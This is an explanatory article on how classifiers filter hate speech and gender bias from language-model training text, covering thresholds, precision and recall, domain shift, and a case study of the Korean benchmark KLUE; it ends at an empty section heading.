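# Filtering hate speech and gender bias out of training text with classifiers: how thresholds are set and where the filters fail

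## How a classifier score becomes a decision to delete text

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text a language model learns from before anyone tunes it for a particular use. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes one with more than four billion documents: web pages, computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Spending one second on each would take a person about 138 years, so the builders sort the documents with software and use their judgement to choose and adjust it.

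A benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models, is much smaller than a training corpus but often draws on the same kinds of sources. Its text needs the same cleaning, and KLUE, a Korean benchmark, used classifiers for it.

Web text contains insults, threats and contempt for whole groups of people, and a model trained on it can learn to produce similar text. Corpus builders filter mainly to make such output less likely. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) places this filtering last in the usual order of work, after removing low-quality text and duplicates. Such text is a more direct concern in a benchmark because people read the items and everyone who downloads the test receives a copy.

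*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to label three million web pages from three collections, and judged only 2.1% to 4.1% of the pages from each collection toxic. Much of the toxic material was sexual content, misinformation, or advice on crime and self-harm. Hatred or violence was promoted on just 0.2% or 0.3% of pages.

### Four kinds of harmful text

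Toxicity is the widest term. It covers language that the people who labelled a classifier's training data judged rude, insulting, threatening or hateful, so its exact edge depends on who those people were and what instructions they had. One influential definition comes from Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines toxicity by its effect: a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of the discussion. "You obviously have nothing useful to add here" fits, although it contains no swear word and mentions no group. (Jigsaw will close the service at the end of December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but a good deal of existing work rests on its scores.)

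*CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of replies to abusive posts, uses the term "offensive language" for profanity or very impolite words that insult a person or group, as in "That referee is a damned idiot." Hate speech attacks people, or expresses hatred of them, because of a group trait such as sex, origin or religion. It need not contain rude words, as in the mild example "I can't stand people from that country." Some datasets also label severe insults to individuals as hate speech.

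Gender bias is a generalised judgement about people because of their gender or sexuality, whether or not the wording is rude. "Women are too soft-hearted to run a company" would be acceptable in many polite conversations, and a classifier trained on labels that recorded only rudeness is unlikely to score it high. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) covers such sentences with a scale from 0 to 3. A text scores 2 if it clearly states a biased belief without much aggression, and 3 if it openly promotes hatred.

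Researchers use terms such as "hate speech" and "offensive language" inconsistently. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) found large variation in terms, definitions and datasets, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats hate speech as a type of offensive language. Two classifiers that both output a "hate" score may therefore have learned to detect different things, and the labelling instructions for their training data are a better guide to what they detect than their names.

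### Block lists, classifiers and resemblance to approved text

The simplest filter is a block list, which removes any text containing a listed word. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Other builders block listed web addresses in the same way. A word list is fast and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores context. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of a word from that list, all referring to a female dog or another animal. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a different list, meant for hate speech, over web sentences that mention named people. The phrase "married to" was among its five most frequent matches. Word lists can just as easily miss biased text. The sentence about soft-hearted women, for example, contains no word that anyone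 would put on a list.

A toxicity classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples which features of a text go with the label "toxic", then scores new text, usually from 0 to 1. It can detect harmful text made up of ordinary words because it weighs many words together. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes a typical classifier trained on 320,000 examples from two public collections of online comments.

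Filters of the third family select text that resembles text the builders already approve of. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) contrasts these "quality" filters, which define what is wanted, with toxicity filters, which define what is unwanted. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains two common methods. In the first, the builders train a classifier to tell approved sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the approved sources. (For GPT-3, OpenAI also kept some low-scoring pages at random, to avoid losing everything unusual.) In the second, the builders train a small language model on Wikipedia alone and use it to predict each web page word by word. They drop pages with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text.

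Resemblance to a reference source is a poor test for hate. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one such filter from Wikipedia articles and another from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that word lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful (the paper's running text gives 93.5%). The Reddit version kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Deleting the same share of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones in both cases. Some of the flags were surely mistaken, which weakens the result, but *What's in the Box?* (2021) similarly found that filtering by perplexity removed many sexual websites and missed much of the hate speech, which can be fluent and well edited.

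### From text to score to deletion

A classifier filter works in four steps, and each involves a choice that affects what disappears.

The builder first splits the corpus into units. Soldaini and colleagues scored and deleted individual sentences, which leaves the rest of a page in place, sometimes with gaps in the argument. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model, describes scoring whole documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of existing corpora, scored sentences but counted a document as toxic if any one sentence was. This rule makes long texts more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one acceptable sentence in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent. A comment of ten sentences then has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and an article of a hundred sentences has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real mistakes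 cluster in certain articles, so the true figure would be lower, but longer texts would still be at greater risk.

Next the classifier scores each unit. Perspective's makers describe its score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic, but people often mistake it for a measure of how nasty the text is. A mildly rude remark in familiar words can score 0.95 while a vicious one in unfamiliar words scores 0.3.

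The third step compares each text's score with a threshold and removes the text if its score is at or above it. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8 for two of their classifiers. The *Apertus* team instead removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages, so the threshold for each language depended on its documents' scores.

The last step is deciding whether to delete or keep each document. High-scoring documents are usually deleted, but *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that the builders of a Hindi corpus moved 498,892 of these documents, about 0.6% of the corpus, into a separate collection for later research.

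### The errors in 1,000 sentences

Suppose that a classifier has scored 1,000 sentences and that careful readers have then checked every one. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Sentences | Harmful | Acceptable | Share harmful | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 24% | 0.60 |
| under 0.5 | 920 | 10 | 910 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
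| All | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 4% | 0.10 |

The base rate is the share of harmful text before filtering, here 40 sentences in 1,000, or 4%. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes the 80 sentences in the top two rows. Thirty are harmful, and the other 50 are acceptable sentences, or false positives. The ten harmful sentences in the third row stay in the corpus and are false negatives.

Precision is the share of removed text that is harmful, here 30 of 80 sentences, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter removes, here 30 of 40 sentences, or 75%. Precision is low even though the classifier wrongly flags only 50 of 960 acceptable sentences, about 5%. Acceptable sentences outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more wrong removals than correct ones.

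Raising the threshold to 0.8 deletes only the sentences in the first row. False positives fall from 50 to 12, and precision rises to 18 of 30, or 60%. But the 12 harmful sentences in the second row now remain in the training text, so false negatives rise from 10 to 22 and recall falls to 18 of 40, or 45%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a classifier that better separates harmful sentences from harmless ones.

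Lowering the threshold can remove much more text. On the web pages in Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%.

The last two columns concern calibration, which is how closely scores match real frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, nine in ten of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. The 30 sentences in the first row average 0.90, so about 27 should be harmful, but only 18 are. Based on the scores, the second row should have 30 harmful sentences, but it has 12. The classifier still ranks sentences usefully, since the harmful share rises with the score, and a rule such as "remove the top 5%" needs only a ranking. Poor calibration causes problems when a builder sets the threshold at 0.8 expecting at least eight in ten deletions to be correct, because with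 this classifier only six in ten are.

Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on 491 hand-labelled web pages. They cut each page into pieces of 500 characters, took the highest score on the page, and set the threshold at 0.4. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.51. Recall was low partly because the labels included harms, such as misinformation, that Perspective was not built to find. Precision would probably be lower on the web at large, because a far larger share of the test pages was harmful.

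### Learning from comments, filtering everything else

The table was easy to fill in because we assumed someone had read all 1,000 sentences. Dataset builders who skip that reading have to rely on the classifier's accuracy on the kind of text it was trained on, usually online comments. The Dolma filters were trained on comments, as was the classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere*.

A corpus contains much besides comments. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus by genre and found that comment sections and forums made up 8.3% of it, user reviews 1.9%, personal blogs 22.9%, product pages 11.5% and news articles 9.0%. A blog may read much like a comment, but a news report or a product page is very different. Such a difference between the text a classifier learned from and the text it is applied to is called domain shift.

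Domain shift can make a classifier trained on web text less accurate on historical text, and vice versa. Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier made for web text on old books and newspapers and found it too sensitive to words like "fear" and "army". They labelled historical texts and trained their own classifier, which *Common Corpus* (2025) warns may not work on web text without adaptation. The *Apertus* team then trained new classifiers mostly on the same labelled texts and used them to filter web pages. They chose the best version of each classifier by its accuracy on a held-back tenth of the training data, half of it toxic by design, and this test could not measure how well the classifier would work on web pages.

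Filters probably do the most damage to writing that describes harm in order to report it. Mendu and colleagues separated web pages that promote hatred or violence from pages that discuss them neutrally, such as news reports and histories. In FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus, 0.3% of pages promoted hatred or violence and 3.5% discussed them neutrally. Their labelling was least reliable on this distinction, so the figures are rough. Still, they suggest that for every page a filter should remove, about a dozen use the same vocabulary and should stay. Comment threads give a classifier few examples of this kind of neutral writing to learn from.

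## A complete case: the Korean benchmark KLUE

KLUE is a set of eight tests of how well a language model understands Korean. In one test the model sorts news headlines by topic, and in another it finds the answer to a question in a passage. *KLUE* (2021), by Park, Han and colleagues, reports that the builders took most of their text from ten sources, including film reviews, Airbnb reviews, Wikipedia and several news outlets. They cleaned it with two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for gender bias. They were satisfied with the results on reviews but not on news, so they left three news sources unfiltered.

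KLUE's builders were unusually well placed to judge, because two of them, Jihyung Moon and Won Ik Cho, had helped create the classifiers' training data a year earlier.

### Training data from the most disliked comments

Moon, Cho and Lee (2020) published that data as *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*. Two young Korean celebrities had recently died, and many people blamed abusive comments. The researchers collected about 10.4 million comments from the most-viewed articles on an entertainment news site, posted between January 2018 and February 2020. From each of 1,580 articles, they took the 20 comments that readers had voted down most decisively. They removed duplicates, one-word comments and comments longer than 100 characters, then drew 10,000 at random from the rest.

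Starting from disliked comments saves money, because labellers who read a random sample spend most of their time on harmless remarks. But it also means the classifier is trained on comments that contain far more abuse than ordinary text does.

Three people from a pool of 29 crowdworkers and three researchers labelled each comment, and the majority decided. Labellers saw the comment without its article and judged whether it showed gender bias, some other social bias or none, and whether it was hateful, merely offensive or neither. "Hate" covered explicit hatred based on a group trait and severe insults to individuals. "Offensive" covered sarcasm, coarse language and veiled attacks. Moon and colleagues discarded 659 comments that labellers had skipped or could not agree on, which left 9,341.

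| Share of comments (%) | Hate | Offensive | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 10.15 | 4.58 | 0.98 | 15.71 |
| Other bias | 7.48 | 8.94 | 1.74 | 18.16 |
| No bias | 7.48 | 19.13 | 39.08 | 65.70 |
| Total | 25.11 | 32.66 | 41.80 | |

(The published totals add up to slightly less than 100.) A quarter of the comments are hate speech, and about one in six shows gender bias. As the top row shows, nearly 94% of the gender-biased comments were also hateful or offensive. Only about 90 comments in the dataset combined gender bias with civil wording. A classifier trained on these labels therefore had very few examples of politely worded bias, the kind one would expect in a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

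### How far the labellers agreed, and how well classifiers learned

Moon and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among labellers with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and random labels give about 0. For hate speech alpha was 0.496, so the labellers disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. For the three-way question about bias it was 0.492. When the researchers reduced that question to gender bias or no gender bias, alpha rose to 0.767. People evidently found gender bias easier to recognise than hate, at least in comments about celebrities.

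Low agreement among annotators harms both a classifier's training and its test score, because another three people might have labeled the training and test examples differently.

The researchers then trained several classifiers and compared them by F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, and it lies closer to the lower of the two. A filter with a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 75% has an F1 of 0.50. For bias, which had three possible labels, Moon and colleagues computed F1 for each label and averaged the results.

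The best classifier used BERT, a language model trained on general text before it is trained for a specific task. It scored 0.681 on gender bias and 0.525 on hate speech. A list of swear words scored only 0.195 on the easier task of separating hateful or offensive comments from the rest. A simpler neural network scored lower than BERT on both gender bias and hate speech, partly because it treated words like "she" as signs of bias and flagged a compliment on a star's looks.

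Giving BERT the labellers' bias category for each comment raised its hate speech score to 0.569, mostly by helping it separate offensive comments from harmless ones. This is evidence that the bias and hate speech labels are related, but a filter cannot use this method directly because new text has no bias labels.

A corpus builder could have learned from these scores that the task was hard and that classifiers beat word lists, but not how many sentences a filter would wrongly delete. Many different combinations of missed hate speech and false alarms give an F1 of 0.525.

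### Two detectors without instructions

For KLUE, the team used newer classifiers built on KoELECTRA, a Korean language model with a later design than BERT. Jangwon Park, another of KLUE's authors, had developed KoELECTRA and shared the classifiers on Hugging Face under the name monologg (2020). Park posted the hate speech detector, *koelectra-base-v3-hate-speech*, on 31 December 2020 and the gender bias detector, *koelectra-base-v3-gender-bias* (2021), a week later.

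Developers usually publish a classifier with a model card, which describes its training data, accuracy and suitable uses. Four years after its release, the hate speech detector's folder held the model, its vocabulary and some settings, but no card. The gender bias detector's history shows only that the folder was created and the model uploaded. Anyone who downloads either detector has to find out from other documents that it was trained on short comments about celebrities.

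One outside group, Shin, Chin and colleagues, tested the hate speech detector in *Hate Speech Detection in Chatbot Data Using KoELECTRA* (2021). They trained it further on the same news comments and tested it on the dataset's 471 validation comments. It labeled 63% of them correctly, with an F1 of 0.63. This F1 weights each label by how common it is, so it is not directly comparable with BERT's 0.525. A frequent mistake was labeling an offensive comment as harmless.

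Shin and colleagues also tested the classifier on replies that users had taught to a chatbot, each rated by at least ten people. It reached an F1 of 0.66, and they concluded that it worked about as well on chat as on news comments. But they had first retrained it on about 316,000 of the chatbot replies, so we can't learn much from the result about how the original detector performs on unfamiliar text. KLUE's builders used their detector on unfamiliar text without retraining it. Even the retrained version had trouble with harmless mentions of minorities. It gave "I'm gay..." a middling score for abusiveness, although only one rater in ten had objected to it.

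### One pair of thresholds

The KLUE team first chose their sources with toxicity in mind. They considered 20 and rejected, among others, a collection of comments on entertainment news that they rated a high ethical risk. They kept Wikitree, a news site that relies on social media traffic, because they knew of no other large source of freely reusable news articles. Its headlines were often sensational, so the team excluded them from the headline test. They also excluded its full articles from the reading test.

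Next they split the documents into sentences and ran both detectors on each sentence. They deleted a sentence if its gender bias score was at least 0.5 or its hate speech score was at least 0.9, which suggests that they were more worried about losing acceptable sentences to the hate speech detector. The training data had separate labels for "hate" and "offensive", so a sentence that the detector classified as only offensive probably stayed in.

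Park and colleagues add that they set the thresholds by hand for each corpus, but they give only this one pair. They may have used the same values for every source, or these may be typical values and they didn't record the others. Anyone who wants to copy the method needs to know which, because a threshold that suits film reviews may work badly for Wikipedia.

The team judged that the method worked well on online text such as reviews but poorly on formal text such as news. They stopped using it on headlines from the Yonhap news agency and on articles from the Korea Economy Daily and Acrofan, an outlet that mostly publishes material resembling press releases.

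The KLUE paper explained the detectors' success on reviews by saying that their training data also consisted of online reviews. That description is loose, because the data consisted of readers' comments under news articles. KLUE's list of candidate sources likewise calls such comments "NAVER Entertainment News Reviews". Film reviews on a Korean portal are quite similar to these comments, since they are short, informal and full of opinions about actors. The detectors had therefore been trained on text that covered some of the subjects of the news and included many famous names, but not on journalists' prose.

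Seven of the ten sources are formal, but the team exempted only three of them from filtering. They apparently went on filtering the other four, which are Wikipedia, Wikinews, Wikitree and a collection of government press material called Policy News. They confirm that a hate speech classifier screened sentences from three of these four for the relation extraction test, in which a model names the link between two people or organisations in a sentence. There was some reason to screen Wikitree. The screening of Policy News is harder to explain, because the team rated its ethical risk as low and its style is at least as formal as a newspaper's.

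Wrongly deleting sentences could distort that test. Its categories include a person's spouse, religion and national origin, and sentences about these often contain words that also appear in abusive comments. Only 40 of the 7,766 test items concern a spouse, and 12 concern a religion. The filter may not have caused these low counts, since most of the test pairs have no relation, but nobody can tell without a record of the deleted sentences.

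### What the builders did not count

Park and colleagues do not report how many sentences the detectors removed from any source, or the precision and recall at the thresholds they used. They also do not explain how they checked those thresholds, for instance how many sentences someone read on either side of 0.9. Nor do they say what went wrong with news. The detectors may have deleted ordinary reports of crime and war, missed bias in careful wording, or both. With a higher threshold, they would delete fewer ordinary reports but miss more bias.

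Part of this gap could be filled now with little work. The detectors are public, and so are the 63,892 Yonhap headlines in the finished benchmark. People read all of these headlines and could report any that were hateful or biased, so the share that the detectors score above 0.5 or 0.9 would be a fair estimate of the false positive rate on Korean headlines. This would not measure recall, because the headlines that people removed are not in the published set.

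### People as the second screen

The team told annotators to report any hate speech, social bias or private information they found while doing their main task, then reviewed the reports before removing anything. In their ethics discussion, they describe this as part of a three-stage process for every task, with the classifiers as the first stage. That cannot be right for the headline test, because its text came only from Yonhap, which the classifiers did not screen, so only people checked it.

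There was little to remove. Thirteen crowdworkers sorted 70,000 headlines by topic, with three people reading each, and reported 194 (0.28%) as toxic. They probably missed some because they were focused mainly on topics. Still, the figure is a rough base rate for unfiltered Korean headlines. The share of hate speech in the detectors' training data is about 90 times as high.

A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable headlines would delete about 3,490 of them. Because only 194 headlines were toxic, its precision would be just over 5% even if it caught them all. Leaving Yonhap unfiltered therefore looks like the right decision, whatever the detectors' exact faults were.

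The reading test draws on Wikipedia and the two other exempted outlets. Here too the team removed items with sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unacceptable content, 173 in all, or about 0.6% of the total. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, so they may have written some of the offending text.

Removals were much more common in a test in which models judge how similar two sentences are. Its sentences came from Airbnb reviews, Policy News and a set of commands for smart home devices. The detectors were applied to all three sources, but the team still removed 1,213 of 14,869 sentence pairs, about 8%, for hate speech, bias or private information. Private information may account for most of these removals, since Airbnb reviews often name the host. The total does not separate the three reasons, so the 8% should not be read as the filter's failure rate.

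Human screening was practical because annotators had to read every item anyway to label it. A benchmark builder in that position can set a cautious threshold, or skip the classifier for a difficult source, with little loss. The team also planned an online forum where users could report anything the screening missed.

### Why the pretraining corpus stayed unfiltered

The team also trained its own language models as baselines for other researchers. It left hate speech and bias in the models' pretraining corpus of 473 million sentences for three reasons.

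KLUE's first reason was that nobody could inspect so much text by hand. That explains why people did not do the filtering, but it is also the usual reason for using a classifier. The second reason was that automatic detection is itself an unsolved problem, because whether a sentence is hateful depends so much on its context, and Korean had only one known hate speech dataset, a small one. KLUE's own experience supports this second reason. The detectors had just performed badly on news articles, which supplied at least 183 million of the sentences, and this time no annotators would read what the filters left.

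The last reason would apply even to a perfect filter. A model trained without any hateful language is a poor starting point for a tool that detects it. The team also had in mind a technique that uses a model trained on toxic text to steer another model away from writing such text.

They treated private information differently. Phone numbers, email addresses and bank account numbers follow fixed patterns, so simple rules could find them, and the team replaced them with invented ones. This changed 1.2% of the corpus. Hate speech has no such pattern, and deleting a sentence that contains it also removes the rest of the sentence.

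### More Korean data, still mostly comments

The shortage of Korean data was brief. *A New Dataset for Korean Toxic Comment Detection* (Park, Na and Park, 2021) still described the 2020 dataset as the only one of its kind and offered a new one with more detailed labels. Later datasets are many times larger and can mark several kinds of bias in a single comment.

Documentation has also improved a little. *unsmile_classifier_v1* is built on the same version of KoELECTRA as KLUE's detectors but trained on a later dataset, UnSmile. Its model card reports an average precision of 0.72 and an average recall of 0.70, and a builder can learn more from those two numbers than from an F1 alone. However, the card's entries for intended uses, limitations and training data still read "More information needed".

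The newer datasets have done less about genre. *Detection of political hate speech in Korean language* (2025) presents a classifier trained on 20,000 comments labelled for political hate speech and incitement to hatred. The subject has moved from celebrities to politicians, but the text is still reader comments on news. Someone rebuilding KLUE with such data could expect a better filter for reviews, but would still have to test it on Yonhap's headlines before trusting it there.

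## Choosing or training the classifier

Only one Korean dataset was available for KLUE, but English offers more choice. A builder can download a ready-made classifier, train a new one, or prompt a large language model to judge the text. A ready-made classifier is quick to try, but the builder has to accept its makers' definition of toxicity and, usually, a training set of online comments. Training a new one gives the builder control over the definition and the data, but requires collecting labels. A large language model needs only instructions, but running it on every document in a big corpus is expensive.

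The ready-made English classifiers are less varied than they look, because most of them learned from the same two collections of comments.

### Wikipedia arguments and news-site comments

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, had people label both collections for public competitions in 2018 and 2019. The older one, Jigsaw Toxic Comments, comes from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The copy in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, has 159,571 English comments for training and 63,978 for testing. Each comment has six yes-or-no labels, decided by majority: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack, which is the closest of the six to hate speech.

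The method comes from an earlier project on personal attacks. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how at least ten crowdworkers read each comment and said whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, the majority saw an attack in 0.9%. To get more examples of attacks, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. This raised the share of attacks to 11.7% in the combined set. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.45, slightly lower than the Korean labellers' alpha for hate speech.

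The Civil Comments dataset is named after a platform that hosted comment sections and released its archive when it closed in 2017. Readers posted the comments on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). The dataset does not include the articles they were commenting on.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw labelled 1.8 million of these comments. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". A "toxic" comment is somewhat likely to make the reader leave the discussion, and a "very toxic" one is very likely to. This wording follows Perspective's definition and appears in the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a classifier trained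 on the collection. By these definitions, 8% of the comments were toxic.

For about 450,000 comments, raters also answered "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and similar questions about sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Their answers are called "unintended bias" labels because they let developers measure a fault in classifiers, which tend to score harmless comments higher when those comments mention certain groups. The labels do not record whether a comment is prejudiced. Neither collection has a label for gender bias, so a filter for sexist generalisations needs other training data.

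Hate speech is scarce in Civil Comments too. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, counted 118,079 insults but only 14,761 identity attacks among two million comments, which include the competition's test sets. The general toxicity score of a classifier trained on this collection therefore mostly reflects insults. The separate identity attack score is better for finding hate speech, though the classifier has far fewer examples to learn it from.

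### Turning votes into labels

Jigsaw published Civil Comments with the share of raters who chose each label. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most comments had between three and ten raters and a few had thousands. A developer can train a classifier to predict the share itself, or first convert it to a yes-or-no label. Duchêne and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if the share was above 0.5, so two votes were enough when a comment had only three raters.

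Wulczyn and colleagues tried both methods on their Wikipedia comments and compared the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Training on shares gave a higher AUC than training on majorities for all four models, and the simplest model rose from 0.946 to 0.956. The gain is a little surprising because the models were tested on predicting the majority's judgment.

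The choice of training label also changes what a score means. Suppose six people in ten find a comment toxic. A classifier trained to predict the share of people who find a comment toxic should score it about 0.6, while one trained to predict the majority's judgment should score it close to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the first filter keeps the comment and the second deletes it, although each score is correct for what its classifier was trained to predict.

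### Cost and length

Word-count models are the simplest classifiers. The Python library profanity-check, for example, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a text. FastText, a library from Facebook, turns words and short phrases into lists of numbers and averages them. The Dolma team chose FastText for their filters.

An encoder is a medium-sized language model, such as BERT, that represents each word based on the words around it. Developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples. Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is a set of three encoders fine-tuned on Jigsaw's collections. HateBERT is BERT trained further on about 1.5 million Reddit messages, many of them abusive. The most expensive option is to have a large language model classify each document according to written instructions.

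Encoders and large models process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and can handle only a limited number at once.

| Type | Cost per document | Text read at once |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (profanity-check) | Lowest; an ordinary processor is enough | Any length, ignoring word order |
| FastText | Nearly as low | Any length, with word order only inside short phrases |
| Fine-tuned encoder (Detoxify, HateBERT) | Much higher; usually needs a graphics processor | Usually 512 tokens, or about 400 English words |
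| Large language model as judge | Highest | Usually many pages |

A builder who uses an encoder on long documents has to cut them into pieces or accept a score based on the opening alone.

### Accuracy on comments and on web pages

"Men say women are stupid" and "Women say men are stupid" contain the same words, so a model that only counts words gives them the same score. Such models can still do well on comments. Wulczyn and colleagues' simplest models for detecting personal attacks on Wikipedia reached an AUC of about 0.95 when they counted words and 0.96 when they counted short strings of letters, which probably catch misspelt swear words better. A small neural network reached 0.966. But these attacks rely heavily on stock insults, and contempt expressed in ordinary words is likely to be harder for the models to detect.

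Duchêne and colleagues trained sixteen models on Civil Comments. The nine BERT-type models had AUCs between 0.979 and 0.982. One of them, HateBERT, scored 0.979, showing no visible gain from its extra training on Reddit. Two recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, reached 0.975 and ran much faster. The comments averaged only 27 tokens, and the researchers suspected that BERT's lead would have been larger on longer text. A faster model may therefore do nearly as well as BERT on short comments.

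A classifier with a high AUC can still flag acceptable text for deletion. At a threshold of 0.5, the nine BERT-type models found 88% to 93% of the harmful labels, but only 31% to 40% of their flags were correct. One likely reason is that the researchers discarded nine in ten harmless comments from the training set, which left it about half toxic, but tested on the natural mix. A classifier trained on so much toxic text tends to score text too high in a corpus with little of it.

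Results on web pages are weaker. Perspective's request limits ruled out using it on billions of pages, so *Data, Data Everywhere*, a paper from Nvidia, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer encoder than BERT, for one pass over 320,000 of Jigsaw's comments. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. On 500 documents labelled by people, its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for Perspective.

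So a team can build a close substitute for Perspective from public data. However, an AUC of 0.83 means that an acceptable document gets a higher toxicity score than a toxic one about one time in six, compared with one in fifty for the BERT-type models on Civil Comments. Both the labels and the text differed, so domain shift may not explain the whole gap. Even classifiers with similar AUCs can flag largely different documents.

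Detoxify's original model has an AUC of 0.986 on Wikipedia comments, but Unitary warns in the model card that comments containing swear words will probably score as toxic whatever their tone or intent. Unitary intends the model for research, further fine-tuning and helping human moderators find harmful content faster. Using it to delete millions of documents without human review is much riskier.

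### HarmFormer, a small model trained by a large one

Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer to separate pages that promote harm, which they call toxic, from pages that only discuss it, which they call topical. It labels a page safe, topical or toxic in each of five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. For example, a guide to recovering from an eating disorder is topical, while a site that promotes anorexia is toxic. Someone building a training set can then delete the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

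The team could not label enough pages by hand to train such a model, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them. They first assembled the 491 test pages that they also used to test Perspective. Two specialists labelled each page independently, with an alpha of 0.77, and the team refined its instructions to bring GPT-4o's labels closer to theirs. Compared with the specialists' labels, GPT-4o's toxic label had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. For hate and violence the figures were only 0.73 and 0.61, because GPT-4o often mislabelled pages that only reported hateful statements or violent incidents.

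GPT-4o then labelled the team's three million web pages, and the team selected a sample with a far smaller share of safe pages than the web has. (They give its size as 258,000, but their training, development and test sets add up to 281,000, which fits the proportions they describe.) They used the sample to fine-tune Longformer, an encoder designed for long texts, with inputs limited to 1,024 tokens.

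On the test pages, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.85 for toxic content. The same test suggests that suitable training data mattered far more than the choice of encoder. HateBERT as published had an F1 of 0.39, and fine-tuning it on the new labels raised this to 0.81. Replacing it with Longformer at the same input length added 0.02, and doubling the input length added another 0.02.

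All these figures have a serious weakness, because GPT-4o also labelled the test set. The F1 of 0.85 therefore measures how closely HarmFormer matches GPT-4o's labels, including the wrong ones. Mendu and colleagues give no result for HarmFormer on the 491 pages that specialists labelled. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were again pages that reported harm.

HarmFormer is also weakest on hate and violence, the category that matters most for a hate speech filter. Its precision there was 0.59 and its recall 0.44, so about four in ten of its flags were wrong and it missed more than half of the toxic pages. Precision on the open web would probably be lower. For sexual content, its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88, which makes it a more promising filter for pornography than for hate.

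Mendu and colleagues tested HarmFormer against labels that did not come from GPT-4o, using a public set of 1,680 texts from OpenAI, 522 of them toxic. The test also included Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta for checking chatbot conversations.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the team's instructions | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
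| Llama Guard 3, given two examples per category | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The team concluded that HarmFormer was better than Perspective, and it did have a higher F1 score. A builder who worries more about losing good text might still prefer Perspective, because only 18 of every 100 of its flags were wrong, compared with 36 of every 100 for HarmFormer. Part of that difference may come from where each tool's threshold was set.

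Instructions written for one large model may fail with another. On the 491 pages, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.83, while Google's Gemini 2 Flash had 0.64 with the same instructions. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, also given those instructions, had a recall of 0.03, so it missed nearly every toxic page. Newer models may well classify pages better, but a builder has to repeat the test after every change of model.

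### The dependence on Perspective

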